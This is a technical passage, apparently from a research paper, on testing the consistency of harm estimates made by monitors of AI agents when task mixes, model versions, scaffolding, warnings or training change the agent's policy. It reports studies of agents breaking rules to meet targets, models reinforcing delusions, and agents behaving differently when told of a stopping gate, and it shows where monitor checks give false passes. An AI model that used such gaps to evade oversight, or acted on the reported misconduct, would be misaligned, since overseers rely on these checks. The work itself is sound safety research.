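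| Steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication tasks among runs still at MILD | 50% | 41% | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| True chance of a violation at the next step | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.470 | 0.399 | 0.317 | 0.224 | 0.119 |
| Average revision at the next step | +0.027 | +0.012 | −0.008 | −0.029 | −0.053 |

Communication runs reach VIOLATED early, so the runs still at MILD are increasingly technical ones. Neither the agent nor any task changed, but an analyst who looked only at the revisions might conclude that the agent was at first more dangerous than the evaluator estimated and became safer partway through. An evaluator given the task type would start at 0.855 for communication tasks and 0.049 for technical ones, and its revisions would average to zero. Even without the task type, an evaluator could remove the drift by counting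 how long each run had stayed at MILD. It would start at 0.452 and report 0.343 after one safe step.

For the same reason, a change in what customers ask for can look like a replaced policy. If communication tasks rose from 50% to 80% of the runs, the chance of a violation at the first step would rise from 0.165 to 0.258 even if the agent stayed the same.

Pooling can also make an evaluator look far more informative than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that outputs the task's failure rate for every run, using no information about the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task.

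Across 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that did not look at the early steps of a run scored 0.945 on the pooled tasks, but 0.5 when the comparison was limited to runs of the same model on the same task. Monitors that looked at the early steps mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 under that same limit.

Such a predictor would also pass a consistency check, because it makes no revisions until the outcome is known, and that final revision averages to zero if its failure rates are right. An evaluator can therefore rank runs well and be perfectly coherent without using information from the run it is monitoring. These experiments concerned failed tasks, and harms may be easier or harder to predict.

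### A new version of the agent

Replacing the model might hardly matter if the tasks and tools determine most of the risk, but Dhodapkar and Pishori's comparison of two models is only weak evidence for this. The rate from MILD to VIOLATED was similar, at 11.6% for Claude Haiku and 11.9% for Claude Sonnet, but Haiku made only 19 runs, with about 125 steps in total. The smallest counts that give 11.6% are 5 violations in 43 steps at MILD, which give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 24%. If the rest of the chain stayed the same, the five-step risk from MILD could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.64.

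An analyst would need about 350 steps at MILD from each model, or roughly 150 runs of Haiku, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate. The labels may also have obscured real differences, because they record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not what the email contained. A model that removed customers' details before sending would get the same label as one that left them in.

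Larger comparisons have found that behaviour does change between versions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 workplace tasks that pressured them to break rules to reach a performance target. The newer model broke rules less often than its predecessor in five of nine product families and more often in four. These counts compare point estimates, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Among the twelve current models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

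In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate answers from two generations of models to the same 726 adversarial prompts. Harmful answers became more common in the newer GPT and Claude models and less common in the newer Pixtral model. Because the prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, these rates don't predict how often such answers would occur in ordinary use.

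A policy can also change while the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" from August and October 2025, in which a simulated user drifted into delusional ideas. In August, the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as positive ones, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. Results for GPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in the testing procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. An evaluator that identified the policy by the model's name would have kept using its old estimates.

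An agent's policy can change even if its weights don't, because the software around the model also affects what the agent does. For this reason, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests six models directly and through three such software layers, attributes its results to the combination of model and software.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026 that did not affect the underlying model service. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added a length limit to the system prompt. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered performance by 3%. Each change reached different users at different times, and the company at first found user complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

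The bug would also have misled an evaluator that read the full record. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the bug deleted older reasoning at every turn from then on. If the record still contained that reasoning, the evaluator's estimates would have depended on text that was no longer available to the agent.

Changing how much an agent reasons can reveal behaviour that earlier tests missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful. The same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of this effect, so switching reasoning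 off may matter much more than shortening it. Kaplan also compared two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much apparent change was noise, a step most studies of deployed models omit.

Some agents update themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent's policy has been replaced or the agent is reacting to its history. If an agent saves notes and reads them in a later session, the notes are part of its history, and an evaluator can include them in the state. If the agent fine-tunes its own model or loads an adapter (a small set of additional weights), its messages no longer determine what it will do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction and points out that changes to the model are harder to inspect.

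An evaluator can add the installed policy version to the state, but it also needs information about how each version behaves and how likely each is to be installed next. Its estimate then accounts for possible policy changes in advance, and the arrival of a new version counts as new information.

### Warnings set off by the estimate

Acting on an evaluator's estimates also changes the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues built ProbGuard, a Markov-chain monitor that acts on its estimates automatically. For each household task, they fitted the chain to 30 recorded runs. They described each state by a few yes-or-no facts and added one to the count for every physically possible transition.

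The chain does not change after deployment. When the predicted safety falls below a threshold, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, naming the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The agent still chooses its own actions. In another mode, ProbGuard stops the run instead. With a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response to low predicted safety | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
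|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stopping the run | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Someone who compared the estimates with the outcomes of the warned runs might conclude that ProbGuard had exaggerated the danger. Perfect estimates would have averaged 40.63% at the start of a run, but only 14.07% of the warned runs ended in a violation. However, the estimates are for $\pi$, the agent without warnings. Write $\pi_w$ for the same agent with ProbGuard running. The difference of 26.56 percentage points is the average of $h^{\pi}(s_0) - h^{\pi_w}(s_0)$ over starting states $s_0$, which is the effect of the warnings and not an error in the estimates. (Part of it comes from unfinished work. About 38% of the warned runs seem to have ended with neither a violation nor a completed task, and almost none did without warnings.)

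The lower rate does not confirm the estimates either, because a monitor that reported a 90% risk at every step would have triggered at least as many warnings. The precision of ProbGuard's figures is also doubtful. With 30 runs and a true risk of 40%, the observed rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. ProbGuard also adds one to every count, which inflates its estimates of rare risks. If one of a state's four possible next states is unsafe, and the agent never moved to it in ten visits, ProbGuard would put the chance of that move at 1 in 14, or 7%. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take at least 530 runs per household task.

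The right estimate for the warned agent is $h^{\pi_w}(s)$. As long as the rule for issuing warnings is fixed, $\pi_w$ is an ordinary fixed policy, and this estimate has the martingale property on warned runs. In the five-level chain, suppose the evaluator issues a warning whenever the unwarned agent's risk exceeds 0.30, and that a warning halves the chance of going straight from MILD to VIOLATED at the next step. For runs still at MILD:

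| Steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the unwarned agent | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.322 | 0.235 | 0.130 |
| Warning | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Its average revision on warned runs | −0.039 | −0.044 | −0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate for the warned agent | 0.347 | 0.309 | 0.272 | 0.235 | 0.130 |

The estimate for the unwarned agent drifts down only while the warnings last. High estimates fall here because they trigger the warnings that make the agent safer. In a slope test, this would tend to look like over-reaction, because high estimates fall by more than they should and low ones do not.

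How much safer a warning makes an agent depends on the agent. Let $r$ be the share of harmful runs that an intervention prevents, and $d$ the share of harmless runs that it makes harmful. Then, for a group of runs with an average harm probability of $h$ without the intervention, the probability with it is

$$h\,(1-r) + (1-h)\,d.$$

ProbGuard's figures imply that the warnings prevented at least 65% of the violations, and more if they caused any new ones. Separating the violations prevented from those caused requires comparing the same tasks with and without the monitor. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) made such a comparison for failed tasks, using a critic with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

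On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions lowered one model's success rate from 64% to less than 39%. Another model's rate stayed at 70% under the best setting and fell by about 4 points under the worst. On household tasks that the agents usually failed, interventions helped slightly. A developer therefore can't calculate $h^{\pi_w}$ from the critic's accuracy, or assume a warning that works for one model version will work for the next. The developer has to estimate $h^{\pi_w}$ from runs in which the monitor was active, or apply the kind of correction used for other off-policy data.

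If the risk estimate also triggers warnings, replacing the old estimate with the new one can leave no value that is still correct after the agent responds to it. At MILD with three steps left, the risk is 0.272 if the evaluator issues a warning and 0.322 if it doesn't. With a warning threshold of 0.30, a report of 0.272 triggers no warning, so the true risk is 0.322, while a report of 0.322 triggers a warning, so the true risk is 0.272.

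An evaluator that kept refitting its estimate to recent runs could alternate indefinitely between the warned agent's risk and the unwarned agent's risk. To avoid this, it can estimate both, using the unwarned agent's risk to decide whether to warn and reporting the warned agent's risk as the forecast. Keeping the estimate for the unwarned agent up to date requires occasional runs without warnings, which developers can do in a simulation where violations harm nobody.

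## Estimates made from another policy's data

Developers sometimes need harm estimates for a policy that has no runs yet, such as an agent they plan to release next week. They then have to estimate harm from another policy's runs, which is called *off-policy estimation*. Here $\pi$ denotes the policy of interest and $b$ denotes the *logging policy*, which chose the actions in the recorded runs.

Even a perfect evaluator for $\pi$ fails the plain consistency check on these runs. After an action $a$, its next estimate averages $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so the average revision is the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive the same result for rewards. Since $b$ chose the actions, the average revision from state $s$ is

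$$E_b\big[h^\pi(s_{t+1}) - h^\pi(s_t) \mid s_t = s\big] = \sum_a b(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The sum is zero when $b$ equals $\pi$ and positive when $b$ tends to choose more harmful actions than $\pi$. The same formula describes the drift of a stale estimate, which was corrected by updating the evaluator. Here the evaluator is already correct, and the error arises because the data come from the wrong policy.

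Take an agent with one decision left, between a risky action and a safe one:

| | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under $\pi$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Harm probability afterwards | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Revision of a correct estimate for $\pi$ | +0.315 | −0.035 |

The correct estimate for $\pi$ is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.085. The two actions are equally common in the log, so the next estimate there averages 0.225. The mean revision is therefore +0.14, and seven logged decisions are enough to put it two standard errors from zero. An analyst would conclude that the evaluator had badly underestimated the risk. An evaluator that reported 0.225 at the start would pass the check, even though 0.225 is the risk under $b$.

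### One weight per step

The remedy is to count each logged step in proportion to how often $\pi$ would have produced it. The *importance weight* of a step is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In the example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the risky action and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the safe one. The weighted average of the next estimates is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.085, which equals the present estimate. In general, for any reported estimates $p_t$,

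$$E_b\big[\rho_t\,(p_{t+1} - p_t) \mid \mathcal{F}_t\big] = E_\pi\big[p_{t+1} - p_t \mid \mathcal{F}_t\big],$$

because the probability of each action under $b$ cancels against the denominator of its weight. The environment's part is the same under both policies and needs no correction.

An analyst can multiply each revision by its importance weight and then calculate the mean revision, the slope or excess movement as before. Weighting only the next estimate would give the same average, since the weights average to 1 under $b$, but it can add noise. For example, if the estimate stays at 0.085 over an uneventful step, the weighted revision is zero, while the weighted next estimate would be 0.017 or 0.153, depending on the action.

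The log may also come from several policies. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) uses episodes that each came from a different policy, and weights each one by dividing by the action probabilities recorded with it. Without these weights, an evaluator fitted to the pooled episodes would estimate the risk of the mixture of policies, as critics do when they train on outcomes from a replay buffer.

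### The product of all weights

Comparing an early estimate with the final outcome takes more than one weight, because every later action also affected the outcome. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the weights together. For a run of $k$ steps,

$$h^\pi_k(s_0) = E_b\big[\rho_0\,\rho_1 \cdots \rho_{k-1}\,1_H\big].$$

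If the harm happens before the deadline, the product can stop at that step, since later actions can't undo it.

The product still averages to 1, but its variance grows quickly. Suppose an agent faces the choice above at every step. The mean squared weight for one step is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8², or 1.64, so for $k$ steps it is $1.64^k$. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of runs of $\pi$ itself that would be as informative:

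| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared weight | 1.64 | 11.9 | 141 | 19,800 |
| Effective sample size from 1,000 runs | 610 | 84 | 7 | 0.05 |

With 20 steps, an analyst would need about 20,000 logged runs to match one run of $\pi$. A typical logged run contains ten risky actions and has a weight of 0.00004. About 87% of the total weight falls on runs with at most three risky actions, but only one logged run in 780 has so few. Most samples of a few hundred runs contain none of these, so the weighted harm rate will usually be far too low.

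Two policies that differ only slightly have the same problem in longer runs. If $\pi$ takes the risky action 45% of the time instead of 50%, the mean squared weight per step is only 1.01, but 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of 608 at 50 steps and 7 at 500 steps. The problem is manageable when runs are short and the policy change is small. Five-step runs keep 87% of their effective sample size under the change that halves the chance of a direct violation from MILD, if the level reached is treated as the action.

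*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some further assumptions, the variance must grow exponentially with the number of steps. The problem is severe in medical records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a treatment policy on the records of 500 patients, with a decision every four hours, and the effective sample size was 1.9. A policy trained only to imitate the clinicians did little better, at 2.46, because small departures at each step multiplied over the patient's stay.

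### What one weight per step cannot show

The one-step check avoids this growth in variance, but it tests something weaker. Let the estimate at the deadline be the outcome itself, 0 or 1. Adding up the revisions along runs of $\pi$ then gives

$$h^\pi(s_0) - p_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} E_\pi\big[p_{t+1} - p_t\big].$$

The error in the first estimate is thus the sum of the average revisions, where each average is taken over the runs that $\pi$ would produce. A single weight corrects for the action at the current step, but the run reached that step under $b$. To average over the states that $\pi$ would reach, the analyst also has to multiply by the weights from earlier steps, which again gives a product of weights.

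Weighting also doesn't help detect an evaluator that never revises its estimate. As in the plain check, every revision is zero until the outcome is known, whatever the weights are.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for value functions in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. They call the one-step inconsistency the *Bellman error* and prove that if it is zero for every state and action, the values are exact. But errors in the same direction cancel between one step and the next, so a large shared bias can leave almost no inconsistency. If the data lack even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the rest. Similarly, if a log shows the agent moving from one state to another and nothing afterwards, any harm estimate will pass the consistency check as long as the evaluator reports the same number in both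 states.

They also found this in experiments with ordinary training methods. Networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but less accurate values than networks trained against a fixed target. This happened even when the policy of interest had produced the data, and the problem was worse when another policy had produced it. A small weighted revision is therefore poor evidence that a harm estimate is accurate, although a large one still shows that something is wrong.

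### Actions missing from the log

Importance weights can only rescale actions that occur in the log. Suppose the logging policy had always taken the safe action. Every weight would be 0.9, and the weighted average of the next estimates would be 0.045. The missing 0.04 comes from the risky action, which $\pi$ takes one time in ten and which leads to harm with probability 0.4. If the 0.4 is unknown, we can infer from the log only that the harm probability is between 0.045 and 0.145.

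The average weight is a warning sign here because it is 0.9 instead of 1. Many analysts divide the weights by their average to reduce noise, but doing so here would remove the warning sign and change the estimate to 0.05, the risk of a policy that never takes the risky action. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 100% of the log when all the weights are equal.

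The usual condition is that $b$ sometimes takes every action $\pi$ might take. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this condition by letting the log omit actions with an expected future reward of zero, since they add nothing to the total. In a harm estimate, these are the actions that can't lead to harm, but the actions missing from a cautious agent's log are usually the harmful ones.

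More runs of the same policy won't fill the gap, as Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, point out. They add a limited number of test runs, called probes, that visit what the log covers poorly. Their method chooses the probe policy to minimise

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ visits a state and action, and $q(s,a)$ is how often the log and the probes together do. For a single decision, this is the mean squared weight, 1.64 in the first example. If the log contained only safe actions, probes that always took the risky action and made up a tenth of the data would reduce it to 1, the lowest possible value. In simulations and on recorded driving data, the method gave more accurate estimates than using the logs alone. For dangerous actions, the probes would have to run where they can do no damage.

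Language-model agents make the condition harder to meet in practice because their actions are free text. Every text usually has some probability above zero, so the condition holds formally, but the log is very unlikely to contain what the new model would write. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had two small models fix software bugs and switched models partway through recorded runs. When the switch came early, about 75% of the runs took a different action at the next step, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched what happened after the switch.

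### Unrecorded action probabilities

Calculating a weight also requires $b(a \mid s)$, which many logs do not contain. The analyst can sometimes recompute it by feeding the recorded text back through the model that wrote it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this on 4,961 chatbot prompts. One of the policies tested was a copy of the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%. The effective sample size calculated from the recomputed probabilities was 26%.

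Smoothing the weights then raised the effective sample size above 80%. Yet the weighted estimates put two policies in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. For policies that differed more than slightly from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled those policies' typical answers. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge model got 94% of the comparisons right. Developers can do the same for an agent if they have somewhere safe to run it.

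When people took the logged actions, nobody can recompute the probabilities of those actions. Pei and colleagues fitted a model of the clinicians' choices and used its predictions in the denominator of the weights. Any error in such a model can make a correct harm estimate look incoherent. If an analyst in the two-action example believed that $b$ took the risky action 40% of the time instead of 50%, the weights would be 0.25 and 1.5, and the correct estimate would appear to drift by +0.013.

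*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) discusses leaving the unknown probabilities out of the weight, which keeps the estimate close to the logged behaviour. In the two-action example, weighting by $\pi$ alone and dividing by the average weight still gives 0.085, but only because $b$ takes both actions equally often. If $b$ took the risky action 80% of the time, the result would be 0.158.

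### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's estimate and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. For a single decision, Jiang and Li write it as

$$\hat h(s) + \rho\,\big(1_H - \hat Q(s,a)\big), \qquad \hat h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is a safety critic's estimate. If the critic is right, the bracket averages to zero after every action, so errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction removes the critic's error. The two-action example shows both cases. Suppose a poor critic gives 0.2 for either action, and an analyst who lacks the weights sets them all to 1:

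| | Correct weights | All weights set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct critic | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Critic reports 0.2 for both actions | 0.085 | 0.225 |

For longer runs, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end. An evaluator that scores only states can use a simple version, with $p_t$ in place of the critic's value for every action:

$$p_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \rho_0\,\rho_1 \cdots \rho_t\,\big(p_{t+1} - p_t\big).$$

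This estimator adds the weighted revisions to the first estimate, and its average is $h^\pi(s_0)$ when the weights are correct. Small revisions reduce the variance because the product of weights then multiplies small numbers. The critic or evaluator must not have learned from the runs used in the correction.

A critic may reduce variance only slightly for harms. Jiang and Li prove that a good critic removes the variance from the choice of actions but not from the randomness of the environment. In the two-action example, even a perfect critic leaves the variance per run at 0.082, the same as for weighted outcomes alone, because nearly all the noise comes from whether the harm occurs. Landesberg and Narayan found that combining new answers with weighted logs was no better than using the new answers alone (94.1% of comparisons right, against 94.4%). When the policies overlapped little, the weighted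 part mostly added noise.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids the product by estimating how much more often one policy visits each state than the other. The resulting estimate has little bias if either these ratios or the value estimates are accurate. For a language-model agent whose state is the full record of the run, almost every state is new, so the ratios are hard to estimate.

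### Learning from a safe baseline

In *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023) use one weight per step to train an evaluator for a policy that may be too dangerous to run. They estimate the probability $S_\pi(x)$ that the process, starting in state $x$, reaches a forbidden state before it reaches a target state. They assume the developers know both a *proxy set* (states that every path to a forbidden state must pass through) and a safe baseline policy for those states.

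The policy under assessment acts outside the proxy set, and the baseline takes over inside it. After each step from $x$ to $y$ within the proxy set, the method updates its estimate by

$$S(x) \leftarrow S(x) + \alpha\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi^S(a \mid x)}\,\big(c + S(y) - S(x)\big),$$

where $\pi^S$ is the baseline, $\alpha$ is a small learning rate, and $c$ is 1 if $y$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. $S$ itself is zero in forbidden and target states. Outside the proxy set the weight is 1. This is *temporal-difference learning*, a form of bootstrapping. The term in brackets is the revision, so the method adjusts the estimates until the weighted revisions average to zero. An evaluator trained this way will tend to pass the weighted check on its own training data, and an analyst should use other runs to test it.

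The paper's example has 12 states and two actions. The policy being assessed takes each action half the time. The baseline takes the riskier action 4% of the time, so that action gets a weight of 12.5. After ten million episodes, the estimates were within about 0.006 of the true probabilities, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.79.

The title's "without safety violation" means that the probability of reaching a forbidden state stays below a chosen limit, here 0.1. By the paper's figures, about 6.4% of the training episodes, or 640,000, would have ended in a forbidden state, compared with 61% under the policy being assessed. The method requires some risk, because a baseline that never took the riskier action would produce no data on it. The convergence guarantee applies to a small table of states that the process visits repeatedly, and a language-model agent's full record does not provide such a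 table.

### What an old log can establish about a changed agent

Some changes leave most of an agent's behaviour exactly as it was. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider changes such as a new gate that stops an agent or refuses some of its tool calls. They replay each logged episode under the new rule up to the first point where the rule would have acted differently. There are three possible results:

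- **The episode agrees.** The new rule never acts differently, so the logged outcome stands.
- **The new rule stops the episode.** No log shows what follows, so the developers declare how to count a stopped run. In the paper, it counts as a failed task, with any harm before the stop included and none added later.
- **The episode continues differently.** The agent would read something that the log does not contain, such as a refusal. The developers need similar logged cases, a new run from a saved state, or bounds on what could happen.

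The log also has to record when each harm happened. On one set of 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a stopping gate kept the harm probability below 0.064. Without the timing, the lowest bound they could certify was 0.159, because they could not tell whether each harm came before or after the stop.

The largest test used 7,200 episodes of a coding agent in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking a stated policy. All of the agent's calls went ahead in the logged episodes, whereas the two proposed gates would refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. A gate was acceptable if the harm probability was at most 0.25 and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, with a margin for sampling error.

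| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that agree | 6,168 | 4,271 |
| Episodes with a refused call | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm probability from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| With reruns from the first refusal | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs with the gate | 0.288 | 0.165 |

The log alone could not settle either decision, since both ranges include 0.25. The lower ends come from assuming that the agent does nothing more after a refusal, and the upper ends from assuming that it always goes on to cause harm if it has a step left. The log contains no refusals, so it cannot rule out either assumption.

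Zhao and colleagues then restored the saved states and reran only the episodes with a refused call. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results. Both predictions were within the margin of 0.015 set in advance, and they led to the same decisions as the live runs, which were to reject gate 1 and accept gate 2. Once the log existed, the reruns took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live. The predictions were too low by 0.001 to 0.008 for both gates and in the paper's two smaller comparisons.

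Replay assumes that the agent does not know about the stopping gate before it acts. The agent's runs ended early more often when the researchers announced the gate in the prompt than when they left it unannounced.

An analyst can apply a one-step consistency check to this kind of change without rerunning the agent. At the first refused call, the analyst replaces the recorded next state with the refusal message and runs the evaluator on that new state. If the evaluator's estimates are correct for the changed agent, the revisions up to and including the one at the refusal average to zero without importance weights. The check can't show whether the estimate after the refusal is accurate, because no recorded outcome follows it.

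Much less of the logged data can be reused when the model is replaced. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them, although the old model reproduced all 99. Replaying the log alone therefore could not establish anything about the new model's risk.

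## How a changing policy hides incoherent estimates

A policy change can make a correct evaluator fail a consistency check, but it can also let a faulty one pass. The false pass is harder to notice because developers usually investigate only failures.

### Errors that cancel

In the example built on Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, where the agent switches to a safer policy after the next step, a correct evaluator's estimates at MILD fall by 0.114 on average. An evaluator with a mean revision of zero therefore has an error of that size. If it starts at the correct 0.454, its next estimates also average 0.454, while the true harm probability averages 0.340.

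The simplest evaluator of this kind has no information about the policy change. Its estimates are wrong only for runs still at MILD, where it gives 0.393 instead of the true value of 0.239. It passes all three tests for that step because the old policy chose the action and the estimates still describe that policy.

An evaluator that follows every policy change can also pass by luck. Suppose that in a quarter of runs an agent's first step turns up a warning sign, such as a password in a file, and the harm probability rises from 0.04 to 0.10. In the other runs it falls to 0.02. An over-reacting evaluator moves half as far again as it should, to 0.13 or 0.01, and takes the excess back at the second step. Meanwhile, the developers are training the agent, and an update before the next estimate lowers every harm probability by 5%. If no harm can happen during the second step itself, the statistics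 for that step are:

| | Mean revision | Excess movement | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-reacting, fixed policy | 0 | +0.0018 | −0.33 |
| Correct, improving policy | −0.002 | −0.0017 | −0.05 |
| Over-reacting, improving policy | −0.002 | +0.0001 | −0.37 |

Under the improving policy, the over-reacting evaluator passes the excess-movement check, and the correct one looks entrenched. A 5% improvement is enough because over-reaction adds to excess movement in proportion to the squared revisions, which are tiny when harm is rare. If each training step improves the policy by a similar amount, the over-reaction can stay hidden throughout training.

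The slope still shows that the estimates are incoherent. For the safer policy to explain a slope of −0.37 too, it would have to cut every risk by 37%, and the mean revision would then be about −0.015.

### Passing on the old policy's runs

Suppose the agent with the confidential file never sent it in any run under the old policy. An evaluator fitted to those runs estimates the probability of harm as 0 at every step. On further runs under the old policy, its estimates never change and match every outcome, so it passes any test on those runs. If the new policy sends the file with probability 0.07 at each of five steps, the true probability of harm is 0.304. More runs under the old policy would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

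*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, places the same condition on its success probabilities. A value of zero establishes failure only under the policy that collected the runs. *TreeHCA* (2026), a method for training agents that use search tools, holds the policy fixed during each round of data collection and defines every success probability relative to that policy. A consistency check within such a round is valid, but after the next training update it applies to an old policy.

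Asking about the new policy's actions does not always help. Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to estimate the value of a fixed policy for a simulated running robot, using logs from increasingly noisy copies of that policy. They measured inconsistency with the next action that the policy of interest would take. For networks trained to minimise this inconsistency, they found:

| Random actions in the log | Mean squared inconsistency | Error, relative to the average true value |
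|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 2.02 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The most consistent network was also the least accurate, because the log doesn't constrain the values of actions missing from it. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that no measure computed from an incomplete log can avoid such failures entirely.

### A policy for every series of estimates

When an evaluator fails a consistency check, its developers can say that the agent's policy changed. They can give this explanation for almost any series of estimates. Let $h^-(s_t)$ and $h^+(s_t)$ be the lowest and highest probabilities of harm by a fixed deadline that any policy can produce from the state at step $t$. If every estimate $p_t$ lies between these bounds, some sequence of policies makes every estimate exactly right.

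To prove this, take a policy $\pi^-$ that attains the lowest probability from $s_t$ and a policy $\pi^+$ that attains the highest. Mix them at every step:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) = \lambda\,\pi^+(a \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi^-(a \mid s).$$

With finitely many states, actions and steps, $h^{\pi_\lambda}(s_t)$ is a sum of products of action and transition probabilities, so it is a polynomial in $\lambda$ and therefore continuous. It equals $h^-(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 0$ and $h^+(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 1$, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals $p_t$ for some $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. Choosing $\lambda_t$ this way at each step gives the whole sequence.

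These policies can be made consistent with the recorded actions. If $p_t$ lies strictly inside the range, let both $\pi^-$ and $\pi^+$ take the recorded action at $s_t$ with a small extra probability $\varepsilon$. This changes their harm probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the mixture can still reach $p_t$.

For the agent with the file, the range is 0 to 1 until it sends the file. Suppose an evaluator swings between 0.90 and 0.10 during a run in which nothing happens:

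| Steps left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of sending per step that makes it correct | 0.369 | 0.026 | 0.536 | 0.051 | 0.900 |

If the policy is fixed and a correct evaluator starts at 0.90, its squared revisions add up to 0.09 on average. Here they add up to 2.56, and a total that large could occur in fewer than 4% of runs. But if the policy changed before each estimate as the bottom row describes, all of the estimates were correct.

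Even if nobody recorded the policy, an estimate outside the attainable range is wrong under any policy, such as an estimate below 1 at VIOLATED. The one-sided checks on best-case and worst-case estimates also still work. ProbGuard excludes physically impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision, and each exclusion can narrow the attainable range.

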